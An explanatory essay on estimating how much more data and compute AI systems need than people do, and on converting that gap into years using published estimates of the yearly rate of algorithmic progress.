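# Converting the brain's efficiency advantage over AI into years of algorithmic and compute progress

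## What the efficiency gap is and why people convert it into years

The efficiency gap between people and AI systems is how many times more resources an AI system needs than a person to reach the same level of ability. The resource may be data (the examples a learner sees) or computation (the arithmetic a learner performs on them). Published estimates range from about 10 times to more than 10,000 times. Developers have been reducing the resources needed to train a model to any given level of ability, and several research groups have tried to measure how fast. People use this yearly rate to convert the gap into the number of years it would take to close if the rate continued.

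### Training and what it costs

A large language model is a program that predicts text using billions of parameters, which are numbers that start out random. During training, developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. Researchers call the model's average prediction error the loss. Models with lower loss are generally more capable.

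Training compute, C, is the total number of operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A standard network uses every parameter to process every token, so training compute grows with both the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out the correction. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

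Data efficiency, often called sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. The usual example is learning to drive. A teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), while self-driving car developers have needed thousands of times more driving data.

Compute efficiency is how little training compute a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If two students use the same textbook, and one passes the exam after a single reading while the other needs ten, they have used the same data, but the second has done ten times the work. Improving data efficiency can reduce compute efficiency, because a developer who is short of data can use extra computation to get more out of it. Patel points out that in one common form of training, a model makes hundreds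 or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would try once or twice.

### Orders of magnitude, effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a 1,000-fold gap is three orders of magnitude. The unit is convenient because successive efficiency gains multiply, but their orders of magnitude add. A tenfold gain followed by a hundredfold gain is one plus two, or three, orders of magnitude. A threefold gain is a little under half an order of magnitude.

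Better methods let a developer reach the same ability with less computation, or greater ability with the same computation. The research organisation Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the accumulated gains from better algorithms and data. If a laboratory uses ten times as much training compute as before and its methods become three times as efficient, it has 30 times the effective compute. It can then train a model as capable as its old methods would have produced with 30 times the original training compute.

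To measure a single improvement in this currency, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain. The recipe has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C plus the improvement.
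3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the unimproved model would need five times the compute to match the improved one, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often settled for a lower bound from published results. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests is more than 20.

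The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. The same survey estimates that InstructGPT, a method that trains a model on human examples and ratings, produced a gain above 3,900 for following instructions, above 130 on some other language tests, and no gain on many more. The compute version of the efficiency gap is the same kind of quantity, with "learn as the brain does" in place of the improvement, so its size also depends on which ability is compared. It may also depend on scale. Epoch AI warns that the simple picture of effective compute assumes an improvement saves the same factor at every level of training compute, but some improvements save more in larger training runs.

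### The scaling law

How loss falls as models and datasets grow is regular enough to fit with a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term, E, is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because the next word can't always be predicted. The second and third terms are the penalties for limited model size and limited training data, which shrink as N and D grow, respectively. A, B, α and β are constants that set how large these penalties are and how quickly they shrink. Researchers still fit this formula, as in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026).

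*Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the fitted values as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents α and β are so small, halving the size penalty takes nearly 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as many tokens.

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. The compute-optimal split is the one that makes the loss lowest for that compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, and that most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they had seen. They tested this by training Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the tokens. Putting both models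 into the formula shows where the advantage comes from:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Both models were trained with the same compute budget, so the whole difference was a gain in compute efficiency.

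One popular explanation of the human advantage is that the brain is bigger. It has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, against perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, and larger models do need less data. Patel replies that size can't account for the whole advantage, and the formula supports this. At the compute-optimal split, the size penalty is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data penalty. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so its data penalty could grow to 1.82 times the old value without raising the loss. Because the data penalty changes so slowly with D, the model could cut its data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Most estimates of the human advantage in data are far larger.

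This claim is about one family of models and extrapolates far beyond the ones in the fit. The fit also assumes that a model sees each piece of text only once. Still, if the formula is even roughly right, people are on a different curve from current models, with different constants or a different formula altogether. Moving to such a curve would require better algorithms.

### The brain as an existence proof

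Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. The brain is therefore proof that a physical system can reach human ability from a small fraction of the text, and nothing in nature forbids a machine from doing the same, though this doesn't show how to build one. The evidence is firmer for data than for computation, because researchers can roughly count the words a child hears but must estimate how many operations a brain performs.

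Patel argues that the genome is too small to support the objection that evolution did most of the brain's training in advance, over hundreds of millions of years. The genome holds about 3 gigabytes at most, of which one or two per cent codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. It could still hold a compact recipe for learning, meaning good settings for the training process and a good choice of what to optimise. I think this is a fair reply to the idea that we inherit knowledge in bulk, but the brain's efficiency still owes much to evolution, and AI researchers would have to find that recipe themselves.

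How hard it is to find is a separate question. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, where birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain why we can learn little about difficulty from such a demonstration. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take extraordinary luck and evolve on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where it evolved, so we cannot tell from our own existence which case is true. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

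Evidence from other lineages avoids this problem, because they did not have to become intelligent for us to be here, whereas our own ancestors did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists octopuses, corvids and elephants among the cases that Shulman and Bostrom's argument can use. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might be very hard to evolve, and should raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible. On some philosophical assumptions, however, the record is still compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. Estimating how long the search might take requires looking at how fast researchers have been improving their methods.

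### What a number of years adds

Because yearly gains multiply, a field that improves threefold a year would close a 1,000-fold gap in a little over six years. At twofold a year it would take about ten years, and at tenfold, three. The ratio alone can make the gap sound unbridgeable because it leaves out the rate of improvement. A figure in years can also be compared with other timelines, such as those for building data centres or passing a law.

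Converting a gap into years can make it look worse as well as better. Shulman and Bostrom made an early estimate of this kind for a brute-force plan to rerun the evolution of nervous systems on a computer within one year. They estimated that this would require 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the day managed 10^16. Commodity computers were taking about 6.7 years to improve by one order of magnitude. At that pace, reaching even the low end, 15 orders of magnitude away, would take a century, and reaching the high end would take nearly two. They added that a cleverer search might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they had little basis for choosing between these figures. At the same pace, the choice changes the answer by more than a hundred years.

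The number of years matters because it determines how much warning there would be before AI learns as efficiently as people do. People would have time to watch models improve and prepare if the gap closed over six or ten years, but very little if a single discovery closed it. The estimate also matters for limits on training compute, which work only as long as compute is a fair guide to ability. Suppose a government restricts training runs above 10^26 FLOP. After a 1,000-fold gain in compute efficiency, a run just under the limit would produce a model that once required about 10^29 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that regulators add a safety buffer for improvements that developers make after the main training run, but considers those improvements unlikely to match orders of magnitude of extra compute. Closing the efficiency gap in compute would have that large an effect,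 and would also allow many more developers to train such models. AI could become capable before it matches the brain's efficiency, though. Patel observes that a company can train a model very wastefully and still profit, because it spreads the cost over billions of uses.

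## Choosing which gap to convert

Published figures for the efficiency gap differ by several orders of magnitude, mostly because people count different things. The best-known figures for data are about 1,000-fold and close to a million-fold, while by one way of counting, a child receives more data than a model. The choice matters for the conversion because, at any steady yearly rate of improvement, a million-fold gap takes twice as long to close as a 1,000-fold gap.

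### Counting words

The largest figure starts from Patel's estimate, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that a person takes in 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. He assumes that people hear and see about 2,000 words an hour over the roughly 100,000 waking hours of childhood, and he counts each word as one token. Models split some words into several tokens, but correcting for this would change the total by less than a factor of two. A training set of 10 trillion tokens therefore contains 50,000 times as much language as a young adult has taken in, and one of 200 trillion contains a million times as much. Patel's "close to a million fold" is the top of that range.

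The 1,000-fold figure is attributed to Jeff Dean. He was chief scientist of Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he left the post to form a startup, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The figure comes from a filmed conversation between Dean, three colleagues and the host Logan Kilpatrick at the launch of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash model. An edited transcript by The Transcript Desk, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* (2026), attributes the passage to one of the colleagues, Noam Shazeer, but its speaker labels are unreliable. It attributes a joke about having twins to Oriol Vinyals at one point and to Shazeer a few minutes later.

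An unidentified speaker in a conversation said that a language model has to see 1,000 times as much data as a highly capable person to reach roughly similar abilities, and that a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime, while a model trains on trillions. The billion figure had appeared earlier, in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, where Shazeer remarked that a person has seen a billion tokens and Dean agreed.

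Patel's figure of 200 million words covers childhood, while the figure of a billion covers a whole lifetime. They assume nearly the same rate, since 2,000 words an hour over 80 years comes to about 930 million. Most of the remaining difference comes from the amount of AI training data assumed. Dividing "trillions" by a billion gives a ratio in the thousands, while a model trained on 40 trillion tokens has seen 40,000 times as much as a person hears in a lifetime. The 1,000-fold figure is a rule of thumb from people who build these models, with no published calculation behind it.

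Some comparisons use a younger person. According to a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, a 12-year-old has encountered about 100 million words, roughly four orders of magnitude fewer than a leading model's training data contains. But the essay's own figures for that data, 15 to 40 trillion tokens, imply a gap of more than five orders of magnitude. The 100 million is also high, since measurements of the speech around young children suggest a few million words a year, or tens of millions by age 12. Counting up to adulthood is usually better, because people mostly want adult abilities from AI.

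### Counting what the senses take in

A child hears words while also seeing, touching and moving. The LessWrong essay tries to quantify this sensory input by comparing the signals that leave a child's eyes with the information in a leading model's training text.

Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, a rate that researchers estimated from recordings of guinea-pig retinas. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.) The two eyes see much the same scene, so the author multiplies the output of one eye by 1.2 instead of 2. This makes 12 million bits a second, and a child is awake for about 200 million seconds before turning 12:

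1.2 × 10^7 bits per second × 2 × 10^8 seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

For the model, the author takes 40 trillion tokens, at the upper end of what developers of open models use. A token is about four characters long, and English carries only about one bit of information per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before them:

4 × 10^13 tokens × 4 bits per token = 1.6 × 10^14 bits

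On this count, the child has received about 15 times as much information as the model. The result depends heavily on the unit. Computers store a token in about 16 bits, and using that figure for the text lowers the ratio to about 4. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made an earlier version of the calculation in 2024, using 80 bits a second for each fibre and a smaller body of text. Extended to age 12, his numbers give a ratio of about 170.

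Patel also allows for the senses but estimates only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Leading models would then still have trained on roughly 100 to 10,000 times as many tokens as a person. At four bits per token, the 12-year-old's visual input in the LessWrong essay would be 600 trillion tokens, at least about a thousand times Patel's total for all the senses. There is no agreed way to convert signals from an eye into tokens of text. Much visual input is also repetitive, since a child sees the same kitchen thousands of times, and the essay's total doesn't correct for that.

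Blind and deafblind people provide a good test of whether all this input is necessary. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects a future AI could train on a single gaming graphics card, replied to the essay in its comments. He estimates from memory that vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. Yet people born blind and people who are deafblind are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. Patel makes the same reply, and adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

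This is a strong reply because, although a sighted child receives a lot of visual data, other people reach the same general ability without it. If Byrnes's percentages are right, a deafblind child takes in at most about 1.2 × 10^13 bits by the age of 12. The text in the essay's comparison contains 13 times as much, so there is still a gap when both are measured in raw information.

However, the percentages are uncertain. According to the essay, hearing, touch and the other senses might together add as much information as vision, which would leave a deafblind child with far more than half a per cent. Deafblind people also handle objects and learn from what happens. In the 2025 interview, Dean suggested that this kind of experience is one reason people need so little data. Infants learn about gravity by picking things up and dropping them, and it is much harder to learn by watching.

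Counting only language is a reasonable default for general ability, as long as whoever uses the count says that it leaves out the senses. For an ability that depends on sight, such as driving, the count should include visual data for both humans and models. As Byrnes points out, leading models also train on images and video, which the essay's comparison omits.

### Counting computation

The best-known figure for the compute gap comes from a short calculation in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation describes as a rough note. It puts the learning in a human lifetime at 10^24 FLOP and compares this with training a hypothetical model two generations after OpenAI's GPT-4. If training compute grew as much over those two generations as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the model would take 10^29 FLOP. That is 100,000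 times the human figure, or five orders of magnitude.

Forethought says this result holds only if each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, but acknowledges that they might be more or less useful. Forethought wants to know how much better software could become before it meets physical limits, so it adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain, such as better teaching material. An estimate of when AI will match people should leave out these further improvements.

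The compute gap depends on the figure for a human lifetime's compute, which is far from settled. In *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at MIT, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein put lifetime compute at 10^27 FLOP. That is 1,000 times Forethought's figure, and slightly more than the largest model had used at the time. With his figure, the gap between a person and Forethought's assumed model would be two orders of magnitude instead of five. An estimate of the compute gap in years should therefore include the lifetime figure it uses.

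Another AI safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, has used a 1,000-fold gap in compute to illustrate a stage that AI might pass through on the way to the brain's efficiency. At this stage, an AI needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top human experts, though it is already better than them at a number of specific tasks. The number isn't based on a calculation, but Greenblatt's definition of the gap is more useful than Forethought's because it specifies the ability that both the AI and the human have to reach.

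### Holding ability fixed

The main mistake is to measure the efficiency gap by dividing the compute used to train the largest current model by the compute of a human lifetime. This ratio grows whenever a laboratory trains a larger model, even if algorithms have improved.

The ratio of a model's training compute to a person's lifetime compute can be misleading. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, was trained with 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 0.6 times Forethought's figure for a human lifetime. By that ratio, Chinchilla was more efficient than the brain, even though it fell far short of an adult's abilities. Forethought's assumed model would use about 170,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla, so the ratio would imply that AI had become 170,000 times less efficient while developers were improving their methods.

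A little algebra separates the two quantities. Let H be the compute of a human lifetime, F the compute of the largest training run, and K the compute that current methods would need to reach human ability. The efficiency gap is K/H, while the misleading ratio is F/H. They are related by

F/H = (K/H) × (F/K)

The two are equal only if F = K, meaning the largest run uses exactly enough compute to reach human ability. If the model still falls short of that ability, F is smaller than K and the ratio understates the gap. If a smaller run would have been enough, the ratio overstates it.

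Suppose that H is 10^24 FLOP and that reaching human ability would take 10^27, so the gap is 1,000. The largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP, which makes the ratio 100. Over the next year, methods become three times as efficient and the largest run grows fourfold:

| | Start of the year | End of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for human ability (K) | 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Largest training run (F) | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
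| Efficiency gap (K/H) | 1,000 | 330 |
| Ratio of largest run to lifetime (F/H) | 100 | 400 |

The gap has shrunk by a factor of three while the ratio has grown by a factor of four. The largest run has also passed the level needed for human ability, so the laboratory now has a model as capable as a person but still 330 times less efficient. Converting the ratio into years would put parity about two years further away for every tenfold increase in the size of training runs.

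Counts of data have the same problem. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens were 7,000 times Patel's 200 million, and a 40-trillion-token training set is 200,000 times that 200 million. The ratio grew because developers chose to use more text, which has been abundant, and because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run. They often don't need that much new text, since according to the LessWrong essay, training on the same text up to four times lowers the error almost as much as using four times as much new text. Patel's count therefore measures how much text leading models are trained on, which may be well above the minimum they would need to match a person at a particular task.

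Measuring the gap at equal ability requires a task that people can do and a score that counts as doing it. The gap is the smallest amount of training data, or of training compute, with which current methods reach that score, divided by the amount a person needs. No one can measure this cleanly for general ability, because models are better than people at some things and worse at others. The transcript and Greenblatt both include that qualification with their figure of 1,000. A single task gives a more precise result, but the result may be very different for another task.

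### Practice and prior learning

Even with a fixed task, it isn't always obvious what counts as data. The LessWrong essay notes that people can become competitive at the computer game StarCraft II in well under a year of play. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, first imitated about 18 years of games between people. It then played against itself for 13,300 years, by the essay's estimate, and reached Grandmaster, the game's top rank. Compared with a full year of human play, the gap is about 18 times if only the human games count and more than 13,000 times if self-play counts too. Both figures also compare a competitive human player with a Grandmaster program, so they don't quite hold ability fixed.

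Byrnes would include the self-play. People also practise in their heads, but someone replaying a chess game mentally isn't taking in much else, so a count of their waking hours already includes that practice. The program's count should include its self-play too. But a developer with plenty of compute and little outside data has good reason to care about the smaller number, which excludes self-play. The right choice depends on which shortage the conversion is about, and the yearly rate has to measure the same thing as the gap.

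Prior learning can change the answer just as much. The LessWrong essay describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed the clues that players usually rely on in a simple platform game. For example, they turned recognisable objects into plain blocks and made it hard to see which ladders worked. When they hid the main clues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish a game that had taken them under two. A learning program, tested on a smaller version, was largely unaffected by most of these changes because it had never used the clues. What people already knew therefore accounted for at least a factor of ten in their advantage in that game.

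Many comparisons let a person use what they already know but make the program start from nothing. The usual remedy is to compare an educated person with a pretrained model. Patel argues that a large gap remains even then. Developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill they want a pretrained model to have, while an educated person can learn another programming language without 100 professors.

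The LessWrong essay counters that a leading model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its instructions, or use a new programming tool correctly after reading the manual once. For tasks like these, the gap between a trained model and an educated person may be small or absent. Patel's examples are skills that developers have to build in through further training, and a large gap is still plausible for those.

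### A checklist, and the learner driver

Five questions fix the terms of a gap:

1. **Resource:** Is it data or compute, and in what unit? Does self-generated practice count?
2. **Ability:** What task must both learners do, and how well?
3. **Human baseline:** Whose learning is it, and over what period? For compute, what is the lifetime figure?
4. **Date:** Which year's models or methods are on the other side?
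5. **Prior learning:** Does it count for both learners or for neither?

Patel's example of a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours shows how much the answers matter. The resource is driving experience, measured here in hours. According to the LessWrong essay, by 2026 Waymo's robotaxis had driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver. Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its driving software in control and a person supervising. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. Dividing by the teenager's 20 hours gives a gap of about 330,000 times for Waymo and 17 million times for Tesla.

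These figures leave out everything the teenager learned before getting into the car. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, and including it lowers the gap to a factor of about 70 for Waymo and 3,600 for Tesla. Patel estimates that the gap is still at least three to four orders of magnitude after this correction, which fits Tesla's total but not Waymo's road miles. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and including three billion would raise its factor to about 1,100. Waymo's simulator is built on Genie 3, a Google model that generates interactive worlds, so a full count would include that model's training data too.

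Ability is harder to hold fixed. After 20 hours a teenager can drive, but not as well as someone with years of experience. The companies' totals also include miles their cars drove after they could already do the job, and those miles keep growing, so this comparison has a moving baseline too. Part of the gap may come from the computer in the car. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, which is less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in a brain. A larger model would need less data, though only up to a point.

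Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of practice with a company's entire driving record, but argues that a fair comparison would still show a gap, because no existing general learning program could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive from 30 hours on the road. The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could match a human driver after about two years of varied driving. Two years without a break is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 900 times the teenager's 20 hours of lessons but less than a fifth of their waking life.

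## Reading the rate of progress from released models

Converting a compute gap into years requires knowing the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed ability falls each year. Researchers usually estimate this factor from the training compute, release dates and measured abilities of released models. The main estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and several have error bars wider than that range. Nearly all of them count gains from better training data as algorithmic progress, because this kind of evidence can't separate the two.

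### Two methods

One method fixes a level of ability and tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. If one model reaches the level with compute C₁, and another reaches it t years later with C₂, the yearly factor is

(C₁/C₂)^(1/t)

If the requirement falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in two years, the annual factor is the square root of 10, about 3.2. With more than two models, researchers plot compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and draw a straight line through the record holders. The slope of the line gives the rate.

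The other method fits a formula to all the models. The formula predicts ability from resources and release date, so its time term shows how much better a model would be if it came out a year later with the same resources. This method uses models that never held a record, but its answer depends on the formula being roughly right.

### The 2024 estimate, step by step

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula of this kind in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, and most later work starts from their result. They collected over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers, and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. About 231 models had all the data the analysis needed, which were a publication date, a parameter count, the amount of training data and a loss on one of three standard test texts. Two of the texts come from Wikipedia, and the third, the Penn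 Treebank, is an older collection of mostly newspaper articles. Researchers had used these texts for many years, so old and new models had scores on the same material.

The starting point was the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which a given number of parameters N and tokens D always produces the same loss. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow over time:

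N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are the yearly growth rates that the fit has to find. The new formula is

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

A model from a later year therefore has the same loss as a larger earlier model trained on more text, even if its real size and data are unchanged. In practice, the team set E to zero because they couldn't estimate it precisely from their data, and they let A and B differ between the test texts.

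Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In terms of doubling times,

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8. The fit gave a doubling time for effective compute of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. So the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2^(12/8.4), about 2.7, each year. People usually round this to 3. The confidence interval is equivalent to a factor of 1.8 to 6.4 a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study.

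That interval doesn't include uncertainty about which formula to use. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula. When they pooled the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit, the halving time was 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The upper limit on yearly progress rose from about 6 times to 256 times. A later calculation with updated data gave the same central estimate of 3 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64, according to a 2026 survey that Anson Ho, the paper's first author, wrote for Epoch AI.

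The intervals are wide partly because there are few models from before 2017, and partly because compute and methods improved together. When a 2022 model beats a 2016 one, the data alone don't show how much of the improvement came from its larger training run. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, but no comparison in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000-fold.

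The yearly rate is also an average over uneven steps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, gave the same improvement as about a 7-fold increase in compute when it arrived in 2017. That is nearly two years of progress at their average rate.

### Later estimates

The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, use tools or reason through problems. Later studies measure ability with benchmarks, which reflect both stages.

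Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before leading models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, much as a chess rating can cover both players and puzzles. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its own ability. They then related ability to training compute F:

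ability = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the gain in ability from more compute with unchanged methods, and b measures the quality of the methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes built with the same recipe, give an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

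Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in it change the estimated rate of progress a lot. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives an estimate of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20 times a year. The team couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was different. Including error bars, the estimates across the three generations range from 1 to 50 times a year. Other ways of analysing the same data gave central estimates between 2.7 and 20 times a year.

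*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used a different measure of ability. The evaluation group METR tests models on software tasks and records how long each task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

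Within two model families that used the same methods at different sizes, the time horizon grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.45. For the horizon to grow 3.3-fold in a year, effective compute has to grow about 14-fold. Actual training compute grew about fourfold, so better methods have to account for the remaining factor of about 3.5. The full calculation also gives 3.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. Like the Llama estimate, this estimate relies on very few model families to measure the effect of compute.

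The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published a much higher figure in December 2025. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least compute needed to reach fixed scores on an average of ten benchmarks. He calculated a separate rate of decline in compute for each score. The median rate was 16× per year, and an average weighted by how reliable Scher judged each rate to be was about 60×. Individual rates ranged from 2× to about 30,000×.

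As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and seven and a half months later a smaller Qwen3 model surpassed it with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, or about 46-fold if the pace held for a full year. After also considering other studies, Scher settled on an estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

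In the 2026 survey, Anson Ho's best guess for the rate of progress, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho is not confident in this estimate. It implies a million-fold gain between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3, which came out almost six years apart, and Ho doubts that the differences in their algorithms alone could explain so large a gain. Ho suspects that much of it came from better data, including text written by other models.

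| Estimate | What it covers | Times a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4; 1.5–64 with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon on software tasks | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| Scher for MIRI, 2025 | Least compute for fixed scores, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200, around an overall view of 20 |
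| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess with post-training | 10 | 2–50 |

People inside AI companies have better data but publish little of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was a factor of about 4 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists his figure alongside similar estimates from outside researchers.

Falling prices reflect the cost of running a model, so they don't measure this rate, though they are sometimes used as a substitute for it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. That cost also falls when chips improve or companies cut their margins. It can even fall while training compute rises, because developers can spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper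 to run.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects four estimates of efficiency progress. The highest, 3.2 times a year, is based on the prices of open models with hardware gains removed. The lowest, about 1.1 times a year, counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training.

### Why the numbers disagree

In the record-holder method, each of Scher's lines is based on only two to eight models, so a single odd pair can produce an absurd result. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, which compounds to about 240 million-fold in a year.

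Many developers also keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Errors in these estimates don't cancel out, because the method looks for the lowest compute at each score, and a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to set the record. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200× a year until Scher corrected the figures for a couple of models.

Fitting a formula avoids some of this, but the 2024 formula assumes that all developers' methods are equally good at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this can bias the estimate of progress in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to data, and the estimate is too low. If developers with better methods use less data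 because they don't need more, the estimate is too high.

Whitfill's evidence points towards the second case. The exponent β, which sets how quickly more data lowers the loss, is about 0.04 in the 2024 fit but around 0.37 in controlled experiments. Progress in data efficiency is a ratio with β in the denominator, so a β nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too large. Correcting for this would lengthen the halving time from eight months to about six years and reduce the yearly factor from 3 to its ninth root, about 1.1.

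Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models in their dataset. Even so, Ho's survey calls the objection potentially devastating, and it is the best reason to take rates well below 3 seriously.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given ability varies by up to 61 times between developers. Improvements shared across the industry reduced that compute by a factor of only 7.5 over the whole study period. The choice of developers in a sample could therefore affect an estimate of progress more than several years of shared improvements do.

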